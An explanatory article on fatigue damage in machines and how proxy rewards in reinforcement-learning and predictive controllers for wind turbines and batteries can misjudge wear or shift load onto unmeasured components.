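# Proxy rewards for fatigue and wear, and the shifting of load onto components they do not measure

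## What is fatigue, and why is it hard to reward a controller for avoiding it?

Fatigue is the weakening of a material under repeated loading. A turbine blade or a steel shaft can carry a load once without trouble and still crack after carrying it ten million times. How fast the damage builds up depends partly on how the machine runs, so the controller, the software that decides what the machine does, can lengthen or shorten the machine's life. Engineers can train a controller by trial and error, scoring what it does, but nobody can compute at each moment how much a movement has shortened the life of the whole machine. They therefore train on a *proxy reward*, a score they can compute, in place of the *target quantity*, the thing they want to improve. The proxy usually covers only one or a few parts, so a controller may raise its score by moving load onto the others.

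Wind turbines are a simple example. A large turbine's blades bend back and forth once per turn, mainly because the wind blows harder at the top of the rotor than at the bottom. On an ordinary turbine, actuators at the blade roots, called pitch drives, turn all the blades about their long axes by the same angle. Individual pitch control (IPC) turns each blade separately to even out the bending. Coquelet, Bricteux and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in *A reinforcement-learning approach for individual pitch control*. The network sets the size and timing of a once-per-turn swing, which the controller adds to the common blade angle. The reward depends only on the average imbalance in blade bending around the rotor, and it rises as the imbalance shrinks.

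In simulated wind averaging 15 m/s, the trained controller took about 1 meganewton-metre off the blades' fatigue load by pitching each blade out and back on every turn of the rotor. Coquelet and colleagues equate 10,000 turns with about 15 hours of wind, so a year of this would mean nearly six million swings per blade, and the reward has no term for the drives that move the blades. They warn that too much pitching may speed up wear in the drives, and suggest adding a penalty on pitch activity to the reward. Their controller moves the blades more smoothly than conventional individual pitch control (IPC), but they do not estimate the wear. The drives certainly work harder than they would without IPC, but how much this shortens their life is an open question. The industry has long worried about this wear. Hummel, Kober and Mulders (2025), in *Output-Constrained Individual Pitch Control using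 an Adaptive Leaky Integrator*, cite it as something that has held back adoption of IPC.

### From loads to damage

The basic data on fatigue come from a simple test. An engineer loads a specimen up and down by a fixed amount until it breaks, counts the cycles, and repeats the test with a fresh specimen and a different amount. Plotting the size of the cycle, S, against the number of cycles to failure, N, gives the S-N curve, also known as the Wöhler curve after August Wöhler, who worked on fatigue in the 1860s. For many materials the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which is to say that it follows a power law, Basquin's law:

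N = K / Sᵐ

K and m are material constants. S can be either the range of a cycle, from trough to peak, or its amplitude, which is half the range. This choice affects K but not m.

Fatigue damage depends much more on the range of the load cycles than on their number, because the damage per cycle is proportional to the load range raised to an exponent, m. *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski, 2014) uses m = 4 for steel, and Coquelet and colleagues use 4 for the steel rotor shaft and 10 for glass-fibre blades. With these values, halving the load range cuts the damage per cycle 16-fold in the shaft (2⁴) and 1,024-fold in the blade (2¹⁰), while halving the number of cycles only halves the damage.

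Real loads do not come in equal cycles, and Miner's rule (or the Palmgren-Miner rule) deals with a mixture by adding up. If a part can survive Nᵢ cycles of size Sᵢ and has been through nᵢ of them, it has used up the fraction nᵢ/Nᵢ of its life. The total damage is

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches one. A part that has been through 1,000 cycles of a size that would break it after 10,000, and 20,000 cycles of a size that would break it after 100,000, has D = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The rule takes no account of the order in which the cycles came. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski caution that order, and interaction between large and small cycles, can contribute significantly to the real damage.

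Before anyone can apply Miner's rule, someone has to cut the load history into cycles, and an irregular history has no obvious ones. Rainflow counting is the standard way to find them. Take a bending moment that passes through these turning points, in arbitrary units:

0, 8, 3, 6, 1, 10, 0

The counting algorithm checks four successive points at a time. If the middle swing is no larger than either of the swings next to it, the algorithm counts it as one full cycle, removes its two points and continues with the remaining points.

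- In 0, 8, 3, 6 the middle swing (8 to 3) has a range of 5, but the swing to its right has a range of only 3. There is nothing to count yet.
- In 8, 3, 6, 1 the middle swing (3 to 6) has a range of 3 and both neighbours have 5. Count a cycle of range 3 and strike out the 3 and the 6, which leaves 0, 8, 1, 10, 0.
- In 0, 8, 1, 10 the middle swing (8 to 1) has a range of 7, against 8 and 9. Count a cycle of range 7 and strike out the 8 and the 1.
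- The remainder, 0, 10, 0, is one cycle of range 10.

Rainflow counting has a physical basis because it identifies the closed loops that appear in a plot of stress against strain when the load dips and comes back. Counting each swing as half a cycle instead would miss the full climb from 0 to 10, because a dip interrupts it. In this example, that would underestimate the damage by 12% at m = 4 and 29% at m = 10.

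Basquin's law then gives each cycle its weight, in proportion to its range raised to the power m:

| Cycle range | Share of damage at m = 4 | Share of damage at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1% | 97.3% |
| 7 | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.0006% |

In a blade, then, a few large swings do nearly all the harm. In steel the middling ones still matter.

Engineers usually report the result as a damage-equivalent load (DEL), the constant-size cyclic load that would do the same damage as the recorded history:

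DEL = (Σ nᵢSᵢᵐ / n₀)^(1/m)

Here n₀ is the number of equal cycles in the comparison load. Coquelet and colleagues set it to one cycle per turn of the rotor. With n₀ = 3, the example above has a DEL of 8.03 at m = 4 and 8.98 at m = 10, so the same load history gives different DELs for different materials.

A DEL has the units of a load, so percentage changes in it are easy to misread. If the DEL of a glass-fibre blade falls by 10%, its damage falls by about 65%. If the DEL of a steel part rises by 10%, its damage rises by about 46%. The two 10% changes do not cancel, and neither is a percentage change in life. A turbine also has more than one DEL. *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* (Bellini, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) computes separate DELs for the tower base, the blade root, the yaw bearing (on which the head of the turbine turns to face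 the wind) and the mooring lines. These DELs come from 600-second simulations, with five random seeds for each wind condition to make the figures more statistically reliable.

### Why damage makes a poor reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ below one. In the turbine case, the state consists of the bending loads around the rotor, the rotor speed, the common blade angle and the swing in progress. The action is the size and timing of the next swing. The controller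 receives a reward once per turn, and a training episode lasts 20 turns, or just under two minutes. The standard theory also assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, and not on what happened earlier.

Fatigue damage fits this scheme badly, first because it depends on the whole history of loads. Suppose the load rises from 1 to 8. The rise closes a cycle of range 7 if the load last turned downwards at 8, but a cycle of range 3 if it last turned downwards at 4. Both cases can have the same state if the state holds only the present load and speed, so a reward equal to the damage just done would break the Markov property. A designer can restore the property by adding the unmatched turning points to the state, but this makes the state larger and more awkward to use.

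Damage is also calculated only after the movements that caused it. *Prolonging Tool Life* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) includes estimated tool life in the reward for robots that use general-purpose tools to move objects and open doors. After each episode, the program calculates the stress history of every small element of the tool, counts stress cycles with the rainflow method, and applies Miner's rule. An element with damage D has 1/D − 1 repetitions left, and the tool has as many as its most damaged element. This reward arrives only at the last step and is zero if the robot fails at the task, so the controller gets very little guidance about which movements caused the damage. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski similarly say that wind turbine control uses rainflow counts and damage-equivalent loads (DELs) only to process data afterwards. Coquelet and colleagues left the DEL out of the reward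 and computed it every 500 learning steps to choose which version of the network to keep.

Penalising actual breakage instead of estimated damage would rarely give the controller any signal, because parts are designed not to break often. A part that would last twenty years of continuous running uses up about one millionth of its life in a ten-minute episode, so the penalty would be zero in practically every episode. Wu and colleagues checked policies already trained in simulation by running real tools until they broke, which is feasible for a small tool but not for a turbine tower.

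### Misjudging a part and leaving one out

Designers who want a *dense reward*, one given at every step, therefore base it on something simpler than damage. This proxy can fail in two different ways.

One way a proxy reward can fail is by misjudging damage to the part it measures. The turbine reward above averages the absolute imbalance, so a load counts in proportion to its size, but damage in glass fibre grows with the tenth power of the load. Ten cycles of range 1 have the same total range as one cycle of range 10, yet the single cycle does a thousand times the damage when the exponent m is 4 and a billion times when m is 10. Coquelet and colleagues mention that a higher power in the reward would penalise large imbalances more. In their training curves, layer normalisation raised the reward slightly but had a less clear effect on the blade DEL, which may reflect this mismatch. Some designers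 try to reduce fatigue by having the controller minimise a norm of the stress, but Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski say such norms do not characterise damage reliably.

The other error is to omit a part. *WFCRL* (Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for training wind-farm controllers, defines a load penalty that grows with the sum of the loads on all the turbine blades. The sum excludes loads on towers and yaw bearings. The benchmark does protect the actuators, but by capping the time each turbine may spend moving them, not through the penalty. The term *unmeasured component* can also refer to a second way for a measured part to fail, such as a blade bending within the plane of the rotor when the reward covers only bending out of that plane.

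A proxy reward can estimate the damage to one part badly, or it can leave out other parts altogether, and the two faults need different remedies. Suppose a machine's life depends on the damage to each of its parts, D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, and the proxy estimates only D₁. A better fatigue model can correct a bad estimate of D₁, but the reward will still omit D₂ through Dₙ.

Adding terms to the reward leaves fewer loads unmeasured, but each new term can misjudge the wear on its own component. In *Power Regulation and Load Mitigation of Floating Wind Turbines via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Dong and Zhao penalise blade bending, fore-aft tower motion, platform pitching, generator speed error and the individual blade angles at each step. This covers much more than blade imbalance, but it still omits sideways tower motion. The blade-angle term also grows with the square of the angle, so it penalises a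 blade held still at two degrees more than one that swings constantly between plus and minus one, though the swinging is surely worse for the pitch drive. The usual proxy for wear in the drives is the actuator duty cycle (ADC), a measure of how hard they work. *Fault-Tolerant Individual Pitch Control of Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* (2020) describes it as a widely used criterion for estimating their lifespan.

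Leaving a part out of the score is the more dangerous error when a machine fails as soon as its weakest part does. Wu and colleagues treat a tool as broken once any one of its elements breaks, and many machines also stop when one essential part fails. Once the blade is no longer the weakest part, reducing its load further doesn't extend the machine's life, and any load that shifts to the new weakest part shortens it while the score keeps rising.

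*Load displacement* is a rise in load on unmeasured components caused by optimising the proxy reward. It can only happen when the reward omits a component, since a component the reward misjudges is still measured. But omitting a component does not always increase its load. In the turbine case, the reward left out the pitch drives, which had to work harder. It also left out the tilting and yawing moments that load the rotor shaft, but Coquelet and colleagues found the DELs there practically unchanged.

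## How is damage known only afterwards turned into a reward at every step?

Per-step rewards vary in how closely they track fatigue damage. The loosest penalise any variation in a load. Closer ones estimate how much each change in load adds to the rainflow total, and a few controllers run the rainflow count itself while they plan.

### Penalising variation

A quadratic penalty charges the controller at each step for the square of the load's distance from its average. The mean of these charges over time is the load's variance, V. The penalty needs no memory of past cycles, and optimisers handle squares easily, but damage grows much faster than variance. For a load that fluctuates randomly around one dominant frequency, Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski give the formula

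damage rate = (1/2π) · √(λ₄/λ₂) · (1/K) · (2√(2V))ᵐ · Γ(1 + m/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and λ₂ and λ₄ are the variances of the load's first and second time derivatives, which together give the number of peaks per second. If the frequencies stay the same, damage grows as V to the power m/2. Doubling the variance doubles the penalty but multiplies the damage by 4 in steel (m = 4) and by 32 in glass fibre (m = 10).

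Variance also averages short periods of severe loading with calm ones. Suppose a load swings steadily with amplitude 1 for ten minutes. In a second ten-minute record, the load stays constant for nine minutes, then swings at the same frequency with amplitude 3.16 for one minute. The two records have the same variance, so they receive the same quadratic penalty, but the second load causes 10 times as much damage in steel and 10,000 times as much in glass fibre.

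Collet, Alamir and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven fatigue-oriented MPC applied to wind turbines Individual Pitch Control*, corrected the penalty by fitting it to rainflow results. They simulated a 2-megawatt turbine with IPC in 10,000 random winds and calculated both the variance and the rainflow damage of each signal. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line, which means that

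D ≈ C · Vʷ

with C and w fitted separately for each signal. The power w came out at 4.92 and 4.90 for the two components of blade bending, where they assumed m = 10, and at 1.98 and 1.96 for the two components of blade angle, where they assumed m = 4. All four are close to the theoretical m/2. The correction separates a calm wind from a rough one much better than plain variance does, but it still can't tell the two ten-minute records apart.

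They wanted to minimise a cost equal to the sum of the damages, each multiplied by a replacement price of 1,000 for each bending component and 1 for each blade-angle component. The blade-angle terms represent wear in the pitch drives, which Coquelet and colleagues had left out of their reward.

A more accurate cost at first made the controller perform worse. Collet and colleagues used the fitted cost in a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the machine to plan the next few seconds, carries out the first movement of the plan, and then plans again. The cost rose sharply, even though the controller's model matched the simulated turbine exactly. They think this happened because the penalty weights changed abruptly from one plan to the next.

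The working version keeps a quadratic penalty and adjusts its weights slowly. The weight on each signal is its price times C · w · Vʷ⁻¹, the rate at which estimated damage rises with the signal's variance V. The controller measures V over the last 100 seconds, and each update keeps 95% of the old weight. If the wind gets rougher and every variance doubles, the weight on blade bending eventually rises about 15-fold and the weight on blade angle only about twofold, so the controller works the blade-angle drives harder to reduce blade bending.

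This controller's average fatigue cost, measured by true rainflow damage, was 27% lower than that of the best fixed quadratic penalty, and the controller did better in more than 99% of the winds. Its fatigue cost was still 46% higher than that of an idealised controller that used the best fixed weight for each wind, which nobody could know in advance. The simulation modelled only the blades' bending out of the rotor plane and left out tower motion, so it could not have shown load moving to the tower.

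### A flat charge per unit of energy

*A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) treats the wear from charging and discharging a battery as a kind of material fatigue. The "load" is the state of charge, the fraction of its capacity that the battery holds. A cycle's depth, d, is the distance between its two turning points, so a battery that goes from 80% to 30% and back completes a cycle of depth 0.5. Rainflow counting finds the cycles, and a cost formula replaces the S-N curve.

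Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, use

Φ(d) = a · e^(b·d)

with a = 0.0045 and b = 1.3. They compare their own method with an earlier approach, published by Cao and colleagues in 2020, that replaces this curve with a flat rate. It takes a sample history, adds up the cost of all its cycles, and divides by the total energy that went in and out:

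k = Σ Φ(dᵢ) / Σ |uₜ|

where uₜ is the energy moved at step t. From then on, each step costs k · |uₜ|.

The flat rate is easy to compute, but it ignores the depth of each cycle. Emptying a full battery and refilling it once incurs the same penalty as taking it down to half and back twice. The rate also depends on the sample of cycles used to calculate it. Kwon and Zhu recalculate it during training from the most recent run, so the controller's own behaviour changes the rate. With their constants, a history of only 0.1-depth cycles gives a rate about three times as high as a history of full-depth cycles. A controller that learned to make shallow cycles would therefore face a higher penalty per unit of energy.

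### Charging for depth as it grows

Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, make the charge depend on depth. Their batteries help to keep the grid's frequency steady by absorbing or releasing energy every few seconds. The group must meet each request as far as it physically can, so the controller decides only how to divide the work. For each battery, the dense reward is

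r = −a · [e^(b·|x + u − z|) − e^(b·|x − z|)]

where x is the present charge, u is the charge added or removed in this step, and z is the *switching point*, the level at which the charge last turned round. The penalty grows as the battery moves further from its last turn. With b = 1.3, the first tenth of the battery's capacity costs 0.14a, while going from 90% to 100% away from the switching point costs 0.45a. When the battery turns round, the distance starts again from zero.

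To handle small cycles inside larger ones, the program keeps a list of every turning point that does not yet belong to a closed cycle. If a battery's charge rises, dips briefly and then passes its earlier peak, the dip has become a closed cycle. The program then deletes the dip's two turning points from the list and measures distance from the older turning point where the climb began.

Srinivasa and colleagues tested the reward on pairs of batteries. Their learned controller estimates future rewards with a network whose hidden layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. They compared it with a naive rule that divides each request in proportion to capacity, and with a greedy rule that maximizes the reward in the current step. After each run they calculated the actual damage with a full rainflow count.

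Their first signal was artificial, with requests of −4, −1, 1 or 5 units over 100,000 steps. The table shows four of their nine pairs of battery capacities, with the damage to the two batteries added together. Rewards are negative, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Capacities | Naive: reward / damage | Greedy: reward / damage | Learned: reward / damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −14.17 / 0.34 | −3.89 / 0.10 | −1.66 / 0.04 |
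| 3 and 5 | −41.64 / 0.31 | −28.41 / 0.28 | −24.57 / 0.35 |
| 10 and 10 | −50.46 / 0.30 | −47.27 / 0.47 | −44.88 / 0.16 |
| 50 and 50 | −12.23 / 0.26 | −11.34 / 0.36 | −9.90 / 0.10 |

The learned controller earned the highest reward in all nine cases and did the least damage in eight. In the ninth, with capacities of 3 and 5, it did the most damage. This mismatch was more common with the greedy rule, which always earned more reward than the naive rule but did more damage in seven of the nine cases. With capacities of 15 and 10, it cut the damage to the larger battery from 0.15 to 0.11 but raised the damage to the smaller one from 0.13 to 0.29. The reward covers both batteries, so this is a case of misjudged damage, not of load shifted onto an unmeasured component.

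The mismatch nearly disappeared on a real signal from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The signal contained 109,846 requests at ten-second intervals. The greedy rule did less damage than the naive one for all 11 pairs of capacities. The learned controller matched the greedy rule in four cases and did slightly more damage in one, with two batteries of 10 units. Its largest gain over the greedy rule was 22%, with two batteries of 100 units.

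Even the rainflow damage in these tests covers only wear from cycling. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that temperature, charging rate and average charge also age a battery, but they leave these out because earlier work found cycling to be a primary cause of wear in this kind of use. A controller could in principle make cycles shallower while keeping the battery hotter or fuller, and neither the reward nor the evaluation would count the added wear.

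### Do the steps add up to the damage?

Kwon and Zhu had earlier used the same per-step difference and made a stronger claim for it: that over a whole run the steps add up exactly to the rainflow cost. Suppose a battery charges from 20% to 60%, drops to 50%, and then charges to 90%. Rainflow counting finds a climb of depth 0.7 and a small closed cycle of depth 0.1. The climb is half a cycle, and the small cycle has two halves, one down and one up. With b = 1.3, the steps cost:

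- 0.68a for the rise from 20% to 60%.
- 0.14a for the drop to 50%.
- 0.14a for the return to 60%, which closes the small cycle.
- 0.80a for the rest of the climb to 90%, with distance again measured from 20%.

The total is 1.76a, but applying the formula Φ(d) = a · e^(b·d) to each half-cycle gives 2.48a + 1.14a + 1.14a = 4.76a. The difference is exactly 3a, or one a for each half-cycle.

The discrepancy comes from the proof in the appendix. Kwon and Zhu start the running cost of each half-cycle at zero, but their formula gives a cost of a at zero depth. The steps therefore add up to a different cost:

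Ψ(d) = a · (e^(b·d) − 1)

The missing constant reverses one of their conclusions. They argue that a single deep cycle is usually better for the battery than several shallow ones. Under the original formula, one cycle of depth D costs more than two of depth D/2 only if

e^(b·D) > 2 · e^(b·D/2), that is, b·D > 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

Depth cannot exceed 1, so with b = 1.3 this never happens, and the single deep cycle always has the lower penalty. Its advantage comes entirely from the constant, which adds a fixed penalty to every cycle. Without the constant, the deep cycle's penalty would be higher by a · (e^(b·D/2) − 1)², which is positive at any depth. The table shows the penalties per half-cycle at full depth.

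| Cost formula | One cycle of depth 1 | Two cycles of depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a · e^(1.3d), as stated | 3.67a | 3.83a |
| a · (e^(1.3d) − 1), as the steps add up | 2.67a | 1.83a |

So a controller trained on the steps has a reason to prefer shallow cycles, contrary to the paper's argument. The version without the fee is also more plausible. A fee would apply to every cycle, even an imperceptible wobble, so the total cost would jump whenever one appeared. A convex function of the charge history could not jump this way, and Shi and colleagues proved that their rainflow-based battery cost is convex. Convexity lets standard optimisation methods reliably find the cheapest schedule.

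Kwon and Zhu tested two controllers on 60 days of data, one trained on the per-step cost and the other on the flat rate. The first earned a higher total reward on 44 days, and on 49 days when they doubled the cost of wear. They scored both controllers with the cycle-based cost, which favours the first because it was trained on that cost. The day counts are safer to rely on than the average gains, because with the cost of wear doubled, the reported average over all days (176.51) is higher than the average over only the days with a gain (172.79), which is impossible.

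The better controller also made fewer small reversals, which Kwon and Zhu take as support for their preference for long cycles. But removing a small reversal from a long discharge saves money under either formula, because rainflow counting records the reversal as an extra cycle on top of the full discharge, rather than splitting the discharge into two shallower cycles.

They also checked two ageing factors that the reward leaves out. An index of wear from high charging rates fell by 39% at the normal cost of wear and by 20% at double that cost. An index of wear from high average charge fell by 23% and 41%, respectively. Optimising the proxy here also reduced the omitted wear, but the charging-rate index depends on the total depth of all cycles, so it was likely to fall along with the measured cost.

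The claim of exactness has another weakness. Kwon and Zhu's controller stores only the last three switching points, which is enough for a dip inside a climb but not for a dip inside a larger dip. Take a battery whose charge goes through 0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. When the last climb starts, the controller no longer has the first two values, so it measures the end of the climb from 0.2 instead of 0 and counts a depth of 0.8 instead of 1.0. With b = 1.3 this understates the total cost by less than 2%, but if damage grew with the tenth power of range, as in a glass-fibre blade, the same error would understate it by more than half.

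Keeping a complete list of unmatched turning points, as Srinivasa and colleagues do, avoids this error. If the program also splits any step that passes an old turning point, the values for the steps add up exactly to a rainflow total that counts Ψ for each half-cycle.

Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski describe another way to store the history, using a set of imaginary switches called relays. Each relay turns on when the load rises to an upper threshold, turns off when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise stays as it was. With enough relays and the right weight on each, the total up-and-down movement of their combined output equals the damage from a symmetric form of rainflow counting. The researchers' three-relay version gave damage on the wrong scale, and they suggest estimating the weights from data.

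Adding the steps correctly does not help if the cost of each cycle is wrong. This may explain why the greedy rule earned more reward and did more damage in Srinivasa and colleagues' tests. They evaluated the damage with a different cost curve from the one in the reward:

f(d) = 1 / (140,000 · d^(−0.501) − 123,000)

Under this curve, a cycle shallower than about 0.44 does less damage than two cycles of half its depth, and a deeper one does more. The reward, however, is always higher when a cycle is split. In large batteries, most requests move only a small fraction of the charge, so a rule that splits shallow cycles could gain reward while adding damage. The results fit this explanation, since the greedy rule did less damage than the naive one only for the two smallest pairs of batteries, where a single request can move most of the charge.

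### What reward shaping guarantees

Designers often add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, and a badly chosen extra can teach the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind is safe. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs and leave only the potential of the starting state, which the controller cannot change. The policies that were optimal before are therefore still optimal. They also proved that any other added term could make a worse policy look optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes to a reward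 that preserve optimal policies.

The theorem shows when a designer can safely spread a final damage penalty over many steps. If the controller is penalized for all its damage at the end of a run, with no discounting, the designer can set the potential to minus the damage so far, and to zero once the run has ended. After shaping, the controller is penalized at each step for the damage added in that step, and the same policies remain optimal. This works only if the state contains enough history to calculate the damage so far, which is why the list of turning points matters.

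Discounting breaks this equivalence when the penalty at each step is just the increase in damage, because early damage then reduces the total reward more than the same damage later. Kwon and Zhu do not discount. Srinivasa and colleagues do, so their learned controller has some incentive to postpone wear.

The theorem holds even if the original reward is a poor one. If that reward covers only blade damage, shaping preserves every policy that is optimal for the blades, including any that wear out the pitch drives. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study shaping for rewards with a separate entry for each objective, but shaping cannot add an objective that the designer left out.

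### Counting cycles inside the controller

The controller in *Lidar-assisted model predictive control of wind turbine fatigue via online rainflow counting* (Loew and Bottasso, 2022) came closest to using the standard fatigue calculation directly. It protects the tower of a simulated 5-megawatt turbine. It uses lidar, which measures the approaching wind with a laser, to plan up to eight seconds ahead, and it makes a new plan every tenth of a second.

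Rainflow counting is awkward to optimise because a small change in the load can alter which turning points form a cycle. Loew and Bottasso avoid this by fixing the pairs before each round of planning:

1. The controller predicts the stress in the tower over the next few seconds.
2. It joins this prediction to the turning points from the past that have not yet formed full cycles. In practical tests there were always well under 100 of them.
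3. It runs the rainflow count on the combined history and notes which points form each cycle.
4. It adjusts the planned blade angles and generator torque to shrink those cycles, without changing the pairs.
5. It carries out the start of the plan and repeats the process.

The cost of each cycle depends on the distance between the predicted stress σ and a reference stress:

cost = w · aₘ · |σ − σ_ref|ᵐ

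Here w is 1 for a full cycle and 0.5 for a half-cycle, and aₘ comes from the material's fatigue curve. If both ends of the cycle lie in the future, the reference is the average of the stresses at the two ends. If one end lies in the past, the reference is usually the stress at that end, and the controller assigns the whole penalty to the future end, which it can still change. But if the stress would pass through its present value on the way to the future end, the present value becomes the reference, because the best the controller can do is hold the stress there.

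The method counts cycles accurately but weights them by size less accurately. At low stress the tower material has an exponent of m = 5, while the best-performing version used m = 2, which makes the optimisation easier. A cycle ten times as large then gets 100 times the weight, instead of 100,000 times. Loew and Bottasso also tried m = 5, but it did not work satisfactorily with the stored turning points.

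The measure of success was profit, defined as revenue from electricity minus the cost of fatigue at the tower base. The rainflow controller earned 30% more than a conventional controller, but the conventional one was not designed to reduce fatigue. A fairer comparison is with a predictive controller that penalises the square of the tower top's speed. The rainflow controller earned 2.5% more than the best version of that controller with a good lidar signal, and 5.1% more with a poor one. With a perfect wind forecast and the longest planning horizon, the controller with the speed penalty earned 0.4% more than the rainflow controller. A well-tuned penalty on motion did nearly as well as a rainflow count, at least for this tower.

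*Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane, 2026) describes a newer controller of this kind, designed by Anand and Bottasso, that learns to correct errors in its model of the turbine while keeping fatigue among its objectives.

The reduction in tower fatigue came with much more work for the pitch drives. With the speed penalty, the blades turned about their axes through about six times the total distance they did under the conventional controller, and with the rainflow controller they turned slightly further. The controllers had a small penalty on how fast the blades turned, but the profit figure included nothing for wear in the drives or fatigue in the blades or drivetrain. A reward that adds up exactly to the damage in one component over time can therefore still leave out every other component. Loew and Bottasso acknowledge that these costs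 are missing from the profit figure and recommend adding them in future work.

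## When does leaving a component out of the reward do harm?

Leaving a component out of the reward does harm when reducing the load on the measured components increases the load on the omitted one, and the extra load costs more than the reduction saves. For example, Loew and Bottasso's tower controllers made the pitch drives work harder, so whether the controllers helped the turbine as a whole depends on how fast the drives wear and what they cost to replace.

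### How load reaches an omitted part

Load shifts most directly when several components share a fixed total. Srinivasa and colleagues' batteries share each request from the grid, so one can do less only if another does more. If the reward covered only one battery, the controller could get the highest possible score by leaving that battery idle while the others handled every request.

In other machines, an actuator reduces the load on another component and wears in the process. In wind turbines, for example, pitch drives wear as they even out blade bending. Engineers can also damp a tower's sideways sway by varying the generator's torque or by pitching the blades separately, which may put more load on the gearbox or the pitch drives. The wear added need not match the damage prevented. A small, well-timed movement may prevent a lot of damage and a badly timed one may prevent none, so how much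 wear it takes to protect the other component depends partly on the quality of the controller.

Load can also pass to a neighbouring machine. A wind turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves slower, more turbulent air behind it, so its control settings affect the loads on the next turbine downwind. A reward based on one turbine's loads would not measure this effect. WFCRL's farm-wide penalty would measure load shifted onto a neighbour's blades, but not onto its tower.

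A controller's actions can also cause damage after scoring ends. For example, if a battery controller ends every training run with the battery full, the battery ages faster while it sits at high charge, but the reward does not include that aging. Discounting later damage has a similar but milder effect.

### Vibration that moves to another frequency

Feedback can reduce a part's vibration at one frequency and increase it at another. A reward that covers only the first frequency will not reflect the increase.

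A theorem called Bode's sensitivity integral, after the engineer Hendrik Bode, limits what feedback can do here. Let L be the loop gain, which describes how strongly a signal at each frequency comes back after one trip around the feedback loop, through the controller and the machine. The sensitivity function is S = 1/(1 + L). (It has nothing to do with the S of the S-N curve.) At a given frequency ω, |S| is the size of the vibration with feedback divided by its size without feedback, so |S| = 0.5 means that feedback halves the vibration and |S| = 2 means that it doubles it. The theorem is

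∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces vibration and positive where feedback amplifies it, so any reduction comes with an equal area of amplification at other frequencies. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

Frazzoli's MIT lecture notes, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (2011), give the conditions and a short proof. The system must be linear, its properties must not change over time, and it must be stable both with and without feedback. L must also fall off at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies, where s is complex frequency.

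The proof integrates ln S around a closed path in the complex plane that runs up the imaginary axis, where the real-world frequencies lie, and back around a large semicircle on the right. Because the system is stable, ln S has no singularities inside the path, so the integral around it is zero. On a semicircle of radius R, ln S is close to −L, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/R², while the length of the semicircle grows only in proportion to R. The semicircle's contribution therefore vanishes as R grows, so the integral along the imaginary axis is zero.

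If L falls off only as fast as 1/s, the semicircle does contribute, and the reductions can outweigh the amplifications. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) works through the case L = (s + 1)/s², where the integral is −π/2 instead of zero. But if a machine is unstable without feedback, its integral is positive, so amplification must outweigh reduction.

A designer can move the amplification to other frequencies but can't eliminate it. Real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein (2003) calls the available bandwidth, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. Without this limit, the designer could spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it did no harm. Suppose feedback cuts vibration tenfold at all frequencies below 1 radian per second. If the available bandwidth is 10 radians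 per second, vibrations between 1 and 10 must grow by 29% on average. If it is only 2, those between 1 and 2 must grow tenfold. Even a 29% increase in a vibration multiplies the damage it does by 2.8 at m = 4 and by 13 at m = 10.

Most learned controllers act in time steps. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), a companion paper, covers this discrete-time case. These controllers can respond only to frequencies up to half their sampling rate, so they cannot spread the amplification over an infinite range.

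Amplification does little harm if there is hardly any vibration to amplify. Suppose a part vibrates at two frequencies, with about the same number of cycles at each, and feedback halves the larger vibration but doubles the smaller. If the damage from the two simply added up, total damage would fall for any m, as long as the smaller vibration started at less than half the size of the larger. This is only a rough guide, because rainflow counting would combine the two vibrations.

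Extra vibration does the most harm at the natural frequency of another part, where resonance amplifies it. Modern tall towers are more exposed to this than older ones. *On the Analysis and Synthesis of Wind Turbine Side-Side Tower Load Control* (2023) explains that newer "soft-soft" designs bring the tower's natural frequency into the rotor's range of turning speeds. Sideways sway is the greater concern because the air barely damps it.

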